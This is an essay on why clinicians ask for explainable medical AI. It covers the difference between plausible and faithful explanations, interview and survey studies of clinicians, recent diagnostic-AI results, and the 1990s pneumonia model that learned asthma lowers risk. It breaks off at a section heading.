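# Why clinicians ask for explainable AI: plausible reasons, mechanisms and spurious correlations

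## What an explanation of a medical AI system explains

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to explain how an AI system reached its output. Doctors have a particular interest in it because they remain accountable for decisions they make with such a system's help, and many available systems give a result without reasons. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, ask readers to imagine a pathology report that says only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". They argue that this would be too little information for many high-stakes decisions.

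Clinical AI takes several forms. A risk-score program takes in age, body mass index, blood glucose and perhaps forty other entries from the patient's record, and returns a number such as a 12% chance of a stroke. An image classifier takes in an image such as a mammogram or a chest X-ray and returns a label ("pneumonia") or a probability. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, takes in text and returns text, so a doctor can discuss a whole case with it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) opens with an example. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves and then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medication has stopped working. The AI model, which has the patient's records as input, instead correctly points to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

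### How a classifier learns

To build a pneumonia classifier, developers collect many chest X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels usually come from radiologists' reports. The classifier calculates a single number between 0 and 1 from the brightness of all the pixels in an X-ray, through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called its parameters. There may be millions of them, and many start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

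During training, a program compares the classifier's outputs for each batch of X-rays with the labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and makes that small change. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels most of the time, and the developers test the classifier on X-rays they had kept out of training.

No one gives the model a description of pneumonia. The labels supply only the right answers, so the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that reduces its error, even one that has nothing to do with lungs. The trained model is a very long list of numbers. A developer can print all of them and find none that stands for "fluid in the lower lobe", because whatever led to a given output is spread across the whole calculation. Such a model is called a black box because people cannot trace how it gets from input to output, even when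 they can see every parameter. Language models learn by the same kind of correction, on text and at a far larger scale, and are black boxes too.

Some models are simple enough to read. A stroke score might add two points for an earlier stroke, one for high blood pressure and one for age over 75, so a doctor can see where each point in a patient's total came from. This is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its terms can be taken as the reasons for its output. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, give regression formulas and decision trees as the usual examples. They add that such models stay readable only within limits, since a formula that is clear with five terms is no longer clear with five hundred. Simple models can also be accurate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point to a stroke model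 that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

A black box needs a post hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method applied after the model has been trained. An example is a program that colours in the parts of an X-ray it estimates mattered most. Durak and colleagues say post hoc methods dominate in radiology because so many of the tools used there are black boxes.

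### Two meanings of "why"

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman has a fever and a cough and is too ill to leave her bed, so a technician X-rays her chest on the ward with a mobile machine. The image has the word PORTABLE in the corner and shows a white patch at the base of the right lung. The classifier gives pneumonia a score of 0.91, and her doctor wants to know why.

One answer explains the disease by describing what in the patient's body causes the finding. Bacteria have infected her lung and the air sacs have filled with fluid, which stops more X-rays than air does, so the area looks white. The other answer explains the model by describing what in the input led to the output. Here, the white patch raised the output to 0.91. A busy reader may not notice that these are two different explanations.

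The doctor's account of the disease can be right even when her account of the model is wrong. This happens if the woman does have pneumonia, but the classifier relied on the word in the corner because the patients X-rayed in bed in its training images were more often the ones with pneumonia. Painting over the patch would then leave the output at 0.91, while painting over the word would lower it to 0.2. The reverse happens if the classifier did rely on the patch, but the patch is lung tissue dying because a clot has cut off its blood supply. In that case the doctor is right about the model but wrong about the disease, and antibiotics won't treat the clot.

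Although the details of the portable-machine story are invented, Durak and colleagues cite studies in which pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers did rely on signs of portable imaging and on the practices of particular hospitals.

Explanation methods describe the model. Cinà and colleagues write that an explanation can be read causally only if the model itself is causal, and a classifier trained in the way described above learns associations. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may still mistake those associations for causes. For example, an explanation might accurately show that receiving a powerful antibiotic greatly raises a patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital. That would be a bad reason to stop the drug, since doctors give it to patients who are already very ill.

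### Plausible, faithful, accurate

People often confuse two measures of how good an explanation is, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well a stated reason fits what a clinician already believes about medicine. A coloured area over the white patch is plausible because a radiologist would look there. Faithfulness is how well a stated reason matches what the model relied on. If the classifier relied on the word PORTABLE, a coloured area over that word is faithful, even though it is implausible.

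Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying failure. An absurd explanation at least makes the doctor suspicious. One that highlights the patch when the output depends on the word looks like a sound explanation, and the doctor cannot tell them apart by studying the image. Plausibility also depends on what the doctor expects, and the clot example shows why this is a weakness, since the patient may have something unexpected.

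The usual measure of a classifier's accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. If the sick patient has the higher output in 90 out of 100 random pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC doesn't show what the model based its ranking on. In a hospital where bedside X-rays are mostly of people with pneumonia, a classifier that relied on the word in the corner could have a very good AUC.

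### What the clinician sees

An explanation appears on the screen in one of a few forms. The most common in radiology is the heat map, or saliency map, which lays warm colours over the parts of the image said to have influenced the output most. It is quick to read, but it shows only where those parts are. Cinà and colleagues use the example of a highlighted kidney. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees the kidney highlighted cannot tell whether the model's calculation picked out the kidney as such or some other pattern in the same place.

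Risk scores more often come with a list of weighted factors, such as plus nine for an earlier stroke, plus four for blood pressure and minus two for not smoking. These items do have a meaning for the clinician. Cinà and colleagues argue that if body mass index and glucose top the list, that may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output is sensible. The list can also give grounds for distrust, for example when it shows no added risk for a laboratory result that the doctor finds worrying. Such a list may be local, explaining one patient's score, or global, ranking the factors that count across all patients. A global list can be correct and still be a poor guide to an individual patient.

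Another form of explanation compares the new image with similar past cases, for example by showing that a region resembles one that turned out to be malignant. Radiologists also reason this way. How much the comparison explains depends on how the developers built the system. A prototype model bases its output on the image's similarity to stored examples. If a separate search finds the similar cases afterwards, they may have played no part in the output. Durak and colleagues also suggest checking whether the stored cases come from patients like the one being examined.

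A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the system's answer. For a mammogram that the classifier rates as high risk, it might be an altered image in which the lesion is smaller or smoother and the rating falls to low. For a risk score, it might be a statement that this patient would not have triggered the alert if their glucose reading had been two points lower. Counterfactuals are easy to follow because people often explain things to each other by contrast, though Amann and colleagues note that useful examples can be hard to produce and take a lot of computation. They are also easy to misread as medical advice. The glucose statement describes only the score, and lowering the patient's glucose may not lower their risk.

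Language models give written reasons for their answers in ordinary medical prose. In the lupus case, a model might write that lupus can inflame the heart, and that an inflamed heart would explain a decline that the clot does not. Nearly all of this explains the disease, and a doctor can check it against the chart and textbooks. It is much less clear whether it also explains the model. Durak and colleagues caution that such text can describe a reasonable line of thought without describing the process that produced the answer.

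### How accurate the systems are in 2026

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped. They must request all other information from a second language model, which holds the case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific question or test order. When they commit to a diagnosis, a third model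 grades it against the published one on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases like these. The patients were simulated, so the study does not show whether real patients would recover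 sooner. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Even with those limits, the results mean that a doctor can no longer dismiss a surprising diagnosis on the ground that computers are worse at diagnosis than people. But 83% accuracy also means that the system gets about one hard case in six wrong, and a physician who would solve about a third of such cases alone is badly placed to tell which ones. The physician can read the system's questions, tests and ranked diagnoses, but these don't show why the language model ranked one diagnosis above another.

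A better record also does not guarantee that people will act on a system's output. Amann and colleagues examined an AI system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher when the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about three in four cardiac arrests unaided. On past calls, the system recognised more of them and did so faster, sometimes by minutes. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who had the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who had none. They seldom acted adequately on the alerts, even though they knew how well the system had performed. Amann and colleagues suggest lack of trust as a possible cause, and the many false alarms may have contributed to it. The alerts also did not show which words in the call had triggered them or how confident the system was.

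## What clinicians ask for and the reasons they give

Researchers usually find out what clinicians want from medical AI by asking them, either in interviews or with questionnaires about invented patients. In an early example, *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the six from intensive care to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the four from the emergency department to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the system ranked as high risk. They then asked how the clinicians would judge the alert and what they would want to know about the system.

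The clinicians repeatedly asked which of the patient's data had led to the output, so that they could compare it with their own judgment. They wanted to see only data that could change what they did next. For example, a patient's age might strongly affect a prediction, but showing it doesn't help if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age. The clinicians also wanted to know how certain the output was. They liked the idea of seeing similar past cases for a difficult diagnosis, but not in an emergency, when nobody has time to study them.

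The clinicians said they wanted explanations because they have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A senior emergency doctor said of a model that departs from the current protocol that if "we don't know why this is occurring, we are going to be nervous". But an explanation would not have been enough to keep them using a tool, which had to be repeatedly right about their own patients. These findings come from ten people at one hospital, most of whom already knew a fair amount about machine learning.

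*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) later combined 44 interview and focus-group studies of AI for diagnosis, with 689 interviewees and 402 focus-group participants. Many of the studies asked about hypothetical systems, so participants had to guess what they would need. In one of these, 25 Swedish clinicians, researchers and managers named transparency as a condition for trusting AI, alongside reliability, quality checks and compatibility between organisations.

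Clinicians who already had an AI system at work were less insistent on explanations. At an American hospital with an AI system that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 13 physicians and seven nurses were generally willing to trust the system without fully understanding it. Among 14 radiologists at a German hospital who had AI software for diagnosing strokes, some examined its results whether or not they agreed with them, some valued it when it confirmed what they had found, and others saw no benefit in it.

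### Proof that the tool works comes first

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed each of them a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early-warning score. The three factors said to have contributed most appeared beside the prediction. The researchers had produced these lists with two post hoc methods, and the lists disagreed. For one patient, one list began with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other left it out.

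This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the model relied on, but the clinicians were mostly untroubled as long as the alert was right. Six of the 14 indicated that they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it is the staff's job to find out what is wrong. Twelve clinicians described the explanation as a prompt to go and look at the patient.

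This makes sense for an alarm, since a nurse can walk over to the bed and check. It makes less sense for advice that is harder to check. One senior doctor made a similar distinction, and would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose. The researchers picked only cases in which the prediction was correct, so the interviews can't show how the same people would have reacted to a false alarm, whether its explanation was poor or persuasive.

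Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a clinician first uses a tool, and less once the clinician has learned from experience how often it is right. They also think that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Both conclusions are believable but largely forecasts. Eleven of the 14 participants had used computerised decision tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three still worked with paper charts. Nobody followed them over months of use to see whether their interest in explanations faded.

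A Spanish study from 2026, *Towards HCXAI* by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, also found that explanation was not the main source of trust. The researchers interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. As grounds for trust, respondents ranked clinical validation (whether the system had been tested in medical practice) and algorithmic bias (whether it treated groups of patients unequally) above explainability. Yet they consistently asked for explanations to aid their own reasoning, and they wanted them in every situation rather than only when they disagreed with the system. The respondents came mostly from Navarra, and Cadena-Yanez and colleagues warn that recruiting by email may have attracted people already interested in AI.

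The Spanish respondents cared more about whether an explanation rested on medical evidence and agreed with clinical protocols than about whether it was clear or simple. This is a preference for plausibility, and an explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its output could still satisfy it.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) re-examines interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts talked about technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. This is compatible with the Spanish ranking, where validation came near the top, because a doctor can want someone to have validated a tool without wanting to read its AUC. The Dutch clinicians did largely leave trust and accountability to institutions. They also reported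 having little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

### Which explanations they prefer

Other researchers show clinicians several explanations and ask which they like. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) did this with 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. Their model estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant reviewed five synthetic high-risk patients and saw three explanations of each prediction.

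In one of the paper's examples, a list of weighted factors shows that the patient's oxygen supply about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average entry. A counterfactual explanation shows that the patient would not have been in the top 5% of risk with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure. A rule states that if four measurements, including heart rate and blood lactate, stay above certain values, changes to the rest of the record are unlikely to alter the prediction.

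All three types of explanation increased the clinicians' reported trust in the model and reported understanding of it. The weighted list had the strongest effects. After each explanation, the clinicians again ranked the five patient measurements they thought most important, and the weighted list changed these rankings the most. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types of explanation together.

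Preferences like these can depend on the case. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, judged explanations of a system that estimates health risks in pregnancy. Eleven chose a combination of rules and weighted factors in each of two cases, and eight did so in a more complex one, a difference of only three people.

Simplicity can also make an explanation less convincing. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, radiology and surgery. It suggests that lists of weighted factors may be hard to believe because of the very simplicity that researchers praise. A doctor who knows how many things affect a patient's survival may doubt a chart that reduces them to a few bars.

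The explanations that Brown and colleagues compared all describe the model, but physicians also seem to want explanations of what causes a condition and by what steps. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report on a study with clinical scenarios, both physicians and people standing in for patients valued these causal and mechanistic explanations. The stand-ins were more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

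### Five uses for an explanation

Clinicians may ask for an explanation to check the output, settle a disagreement with it, answer for the decision, explain it to the patient, or learn. Some of these aims call for an explanation of the model and others for an explanation of the disease. The invented patient with fever, cough and a white patch on her X-ray can illustrate the difference.

**Checking the output.** A doctor who sees a pneumonia score of 0.91 and is still undecided can use an explanation of the disease to check whether pneumonia fits the patient's fever, cough and blood tests. But she needs a faithful explanation of the model to find out that the classifier relied on a word in the corner of the image. The claim that explanations let clinicians spot recommendations made for bad reasons can be called the argument from checking. It is a large part of the case for explainable medical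 AI, and it depends entirely on explanations of the model.

When a system contradicts a doctor's opinion, as in both of the Toronto scenarios, an explanation of the model can help her settle the disagreement by showing where the two differ. The system may have used a laboratory result that came back after she last looked, or it may have raised a cardiac arrest alarm because the blood pressure reading fell suddenly when the cuff slipped off the patient's arm. She may also notice that the system lacks relevant information. The Australian clinicians wanted such tools to take in patients' medical histories and, for children, the parents' concerns. She then needs medical knowledge to decide whether she or the system is right.

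The Spanish respondents also had good reason to want explanations even when they agreed with a system. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia will naturally feel surer if the classifier agrees, but she should not if the classifier relied only on the label.

One reason clinicians give for wanting explainable AI is that they have to answer for their decisions. A colleague, a relative or a court may ask a clinician why she prescribed antibiotics. She will answer with her findings and the medical knowledge about them, which is an explanation of the disease. Saying that the system gave a lot of weight to the lower right lung would be a weak defence. An explanation of the model matters more if she is asked why she followed the system or overruled it.

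Increasing clinicians' trust in a system will not remove their worry about responsibility. Röber and colleagues' interviewees were uneasy about taking responsibility for decisions even when they trusted the AI enough, and *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors already order extra tests partly to protect themselves against negligence claims. Clinicians can also use reasons to win arguments with colleagues, and reasons used this way only have to be convincing. A junior doctor in the Australian study expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" within the clinical team, since people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition.

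Patients want to know what is wrong with them, how sure the doctor is and what happens next. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, contrasts their needs with those of specialists. A doctor examining the bowel with a camera may need to see where the AI system located a lesion, and a pathologist may need to trace its output to features of the tissue. Patients need plain language that separates the system's estimate from the clinician's recommendation. Most of what patients need is an explanation of the disease. If they do find counterfactuals especially satisfying, the risk that they mistake one for medical advice matters more.

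**Learning.** Two of the Australian participants thought explanations would be most useful to less experienced staff, who are still learning to reason about patients. But trainees need explanations of the disease, and explanations of a model are a risky substitute. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research group that works on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis and an explanation tool that names low blood pressure as the leading factor. A trainee could easily conclude that low blood pressure causes sepsis, when in fact sepsis lowers blood pressure.

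Clinicians also have to learn the tool. The Toronto group wanted to develop "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". Clinicians can learn much of this from experience with many patients, and a global explanation of the model might help them learn it faster.

A language model's fluent medical reasons can therefore serve three of the five aims quite well (answering for a decision, telling the patient and learning medicine), even if they have little to do with how the model reached its answer. They don't help a doctor who wants to know whether the system reached its answer for a bad reason. Asking clinicians only whether they "want explanations" won't reveal this difference, because a doctor with any of the five aims would say yes.

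### Why liking an explanation does not show that it helps

A rating study measures what people report about an explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the statements and questions that researchers put to users, such as whether they are satisfied with the explanations, whether the explanations are too long, and whether they would help to justify a decision to patients and colleagues. A clinician could honestly rate an unfaithful explanation favourably on all three.

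In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated explanations for plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness, but these ratings did not match their willingness to use the explanations. They would rather not use AI-generated ones to explain a case to a colleague. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, whether simple or ambiguous.

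Research outside medicine has found a similar gap between satisfaction and understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment in which counterfactual explanations raised people's satisfaction and trust but did not make their predictions significantly more accurate than simpler explanations did. In another experiment, counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting an AI system's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident.

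Many studies measure trust instead of satisfaction. Rosenbacke's 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, covered ten studies in which practising clinicians had used AI with explanations. Explanations increased trust in five studies and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. More importantly, Rosenbacke points out that greater trust is not in itself a benefit, because it does harm when the system is wrong.

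*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice makes people trust it. The American study of 39 clinicians could not detect this danger, because the model's warnings were reasonable in every case. Brown and colleagues took their five patients from records that the model placed in the top 5% of risk, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had an expert clinician confirm that each case looked realistic and dangerous. It was therefore reasonable for clinicians to trust the model more. The study would have needed some bad predictions to test whether explanations help clinicians tell them from good ones.

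Invented cases also leave out much of what makes clinical work difficult. Brown and colleagues' participants spent an average of 48 minutes on the survey, received a $50 gift card, and had no other patients waiting. On a ward, the same explanation might appear beside the tenth alarm of a shift, and the clinician might not read it. Preferences can still help designers, because an explanation that clinicians find confusing or irrelevant is unlikely to help anyone. But preferences don't show whether an explanation improves care, which depends on what clinicians do after seeing it and what happens to their patients.

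The gastroenterology review proposes a more direct test. One group of clinicians would see only a prediction, a second would also see an explanation, and a third would see both, along with how uncertain the system was. The researchers would record how often clinicians overruled the system and how often they followed it when it was wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study that tested 457 American clinicians on invented cases. Biased AI predictions made their diagnoses less accurate, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore accuracy.

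## Plausibility: checking a recommendation against medical knowledge

Doctors form ideas early about what is wrong with a patient. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes studies from the 1970s in which physicians and medical students thought aloud while examining people playing patients. They soon settled on one or a few hypotheses, then looked for findings that would confirm or refute them. Students worked the same way as experts, but the experts had better hypotheses.

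Many of these hypotheses come from recognising a pattern. In *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers*, a nurse heard about a man whose chest had hurt on the right side for a week and who now had painful spots there, and immediately thought of shingles. The nurses in the study knew that a first idea can be wrong and reviewed their own thinking to avoid settling on one too soon.

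A finding helps a doctor choose between two diagnoses only if it is more common with one than with the other. The invented woman with the white patch on her X-ray might have pneumonia or a clot in the lung. Both can cause a white patch, so the patch doesn't help much in telling them apart. A swollen, painful calf would make a clot more likely, since clots in the lungs often start in the leg.

Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia a score of 0.91 and the doctor learns that the score came from the patch. She has already counted that finding, so the swollen calf is as worrying as before. With only the score, she couldn't tell whether it repeated what she knew or added to it. She could treat it like a laboratory test with a known error rate, but she would have to guess how to combine it with her other findings.

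*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who wanted reasons they could check against their own medical knowledge. They were using an AI system that estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from video. When it gave one infant a risk of 8%, a clinician broadly agreed but wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1%. It helped to show the clinicians which parts of the video had raised the estimate, so that they could watch those parts again and judge the movements for themselves. The developers had expected them to ask for technical explanations of how the system worked.

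### The asthma rule

The best-known case of doctors catching a dangerous pattern by reading a model's reasons comes from the 1990s. A project based at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. About 11% of the hospital patients in its data died, so sending the wrong patient home could be fatal, but unnecessary admissions were expensive. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites a cost of $7,517 for a patient treated in hospital in 1994 and at most $421 for one treated at home.

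Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could consider home treatment for those with a low predicted risk. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, training the models on 9,847 patients and testing them on the other 4,352. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and laboratory results, and whether the patient had died.

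One of the eight methods produced rules that anyone can read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the program learned a more surprising rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

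The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and may seek help sooner. Faster and more aggressive treatment had apparently brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

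The association was therefore true in the data but a bad basis for deciding whom to send home. Asthma patients were at low risk because of the treatment they received. If a model had classed them as low-risk and doctors had sent them home, they would have lost that treatment. Caruana points out that the same pattern would be useful to an insurance company forecasting how many patients will die, since the forecast needs to reflect that asthma patients usually survive, whatever the reason.

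The researchers already knew that their data had a general weakness, since every patient had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues write in their 1997 paper that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption was probably false for the patients the asthma rule identified.

### Why the researchers shelved the neural network

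The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are black boxes. Nobody found the asthma pattern inside one, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it because their training data included similar patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this problem alone would not have ruled the networks out, because they could have retrained them without the asthma patients, removed asthma from the list of findings, or changed the training data so that every asthma patient counted as a death. They worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

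The researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight and adds the results. Their logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this error by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

The size of the accuracy loss from this decision is less clear than the story usually suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match the results in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper, which used a second group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications as well as deaths. But in that paper logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on fewer patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting its variables caused the drop. A readable rule-based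 model reached 0.85. On the original 14,199 patients, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other over the range the researchers examined.

Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice would reduce admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. They stress that the estimate is preliminary and assumes that patients the model would send home would do as well there as they actually did, even those who were treated in hospital. The asthma rule is a reason to doubt this assumption.

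### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with interactions. A generalised additive model gives each finding its own curve, which shows how much each value of that finding raises or lowers the predicted risk, and adds up the results. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, had proposed adding a small number of terms for pairs of findings, because models without them were often less accurate. The formula is:

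log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. The left side is the log odds of death, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk and lower numbers mean a lower risk. β₀ is the starting value for every patient. Each fⱼ is the curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of findings, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 46 single-finding terms and 10 pair terms.

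The age term lowers the score by about 0.27 for anyone under 50. It then rises slowly to zero at about 70, so it has no effect at that age. It adds 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86.

A starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If every other term were zero, a 40-year-old would have a risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a full point, which would raise the 86-year-old's risk to about 30%. A doctor can follow the whole calculation and disagree with any part of it.

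On the test patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a random forest (a black box made of many decision trees) at 0.846. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues could correct this by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

The readable model also showed that the earlier worry about hidden patterns was justified. It had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that the rule-based program had missed. The researchers suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive treatment.

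Caruana advises against removing such findings from the data before training. Part of asthma's effect could then shift to related findings, such as wheezing, where the pattern would be harder to see. It is better to let the model learn a visible term for asthma and edit it afterwards.

### The argument from checking

The asthma case is a model for what many people hope explanations will do in medicine. The argument from checking, which rests on this hope, has four premises:

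1. The reason can be put in medical terms.
2. The clinician can recognise a bad reason.
3. The stated reason is the model's real one.
4. The clinician acts on what they see.

All of these conditions held for the rule-based model. Asthma is a medical term, the doctors could see what was wrong with the rule, the rule was part of the model, and the researchers acted on it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The doctors were in a meeting, where they could discuss a rule that covered all patients, and nobody was waiting for treatment. A doctor on a ward might see only one patient's score, with asthma listed among several factors that lowered it.

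For this check to work, explanations must also look wrong sometimes. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) says an explanation should faithfully reflect the model's decision process, so that users can find errors by judging the explanation's plausibility. A faithful explanation has to look absurd if the model relies on something absurd, such as the word PORTABLE in the corner of an X-ray.

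*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that many measures of explanation quality give higher scores to explanations that match what people already believe. A developer who relied on such a measure could choose an explanation method that hides a model's absurd reasons. Experiments are needed to test whether explanation methods show what a model relied on and whether clinicians act on what they see. Whether clinicians can recognise a bad reason also depends partly on medicine itself, because a reason that looks wrong can be right, or the reverse.

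### When a true reason looks implausible

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress or diet. Most thought bacteria could not survive long in stomach acid. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found curved bacteria in stomach samples from most of the ulcer patients they examined and suggested that the bacteria caused the disease. Many specialists didn't believe them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but even this did not settle the question.

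Trials eventually showed that ulcers seldom came back once antibiotics had killed the bacteria. In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

If a hospital's AI system in 1985 had recommended antibiotics for an ulcer and correctly named bacteria as the cause, many stomach specialists would have rejected the advice because of that explanation. They might have been more willing to try it if they had seen only the recommendation and the system's good record of past results.

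A similar problem can arise with an ordinary risk model. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week, and this regular care made an emergency return less likely. A doctor might think the term was a mistake, since someone who visits a hospital that often must be very ill, but deleting it would have made the model worse.

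Clinicians can still reasonably be suspicious of a surprising reason, because many odd patterns come from how hospitals treat patients or record data. But suspicion should lead to an investigation. The doctors in the pneumonia project asked why the asthma rule might be true instead of simply rejecting it, and they learned when it would be dangerous. Investigating matters more as AI systems improve, because a larger share of their surprising answers will be right. In 2026, Microsoft's system solved more than twice as many difficult cases as the physicians it was compared with.

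### When a false reason looks plausible

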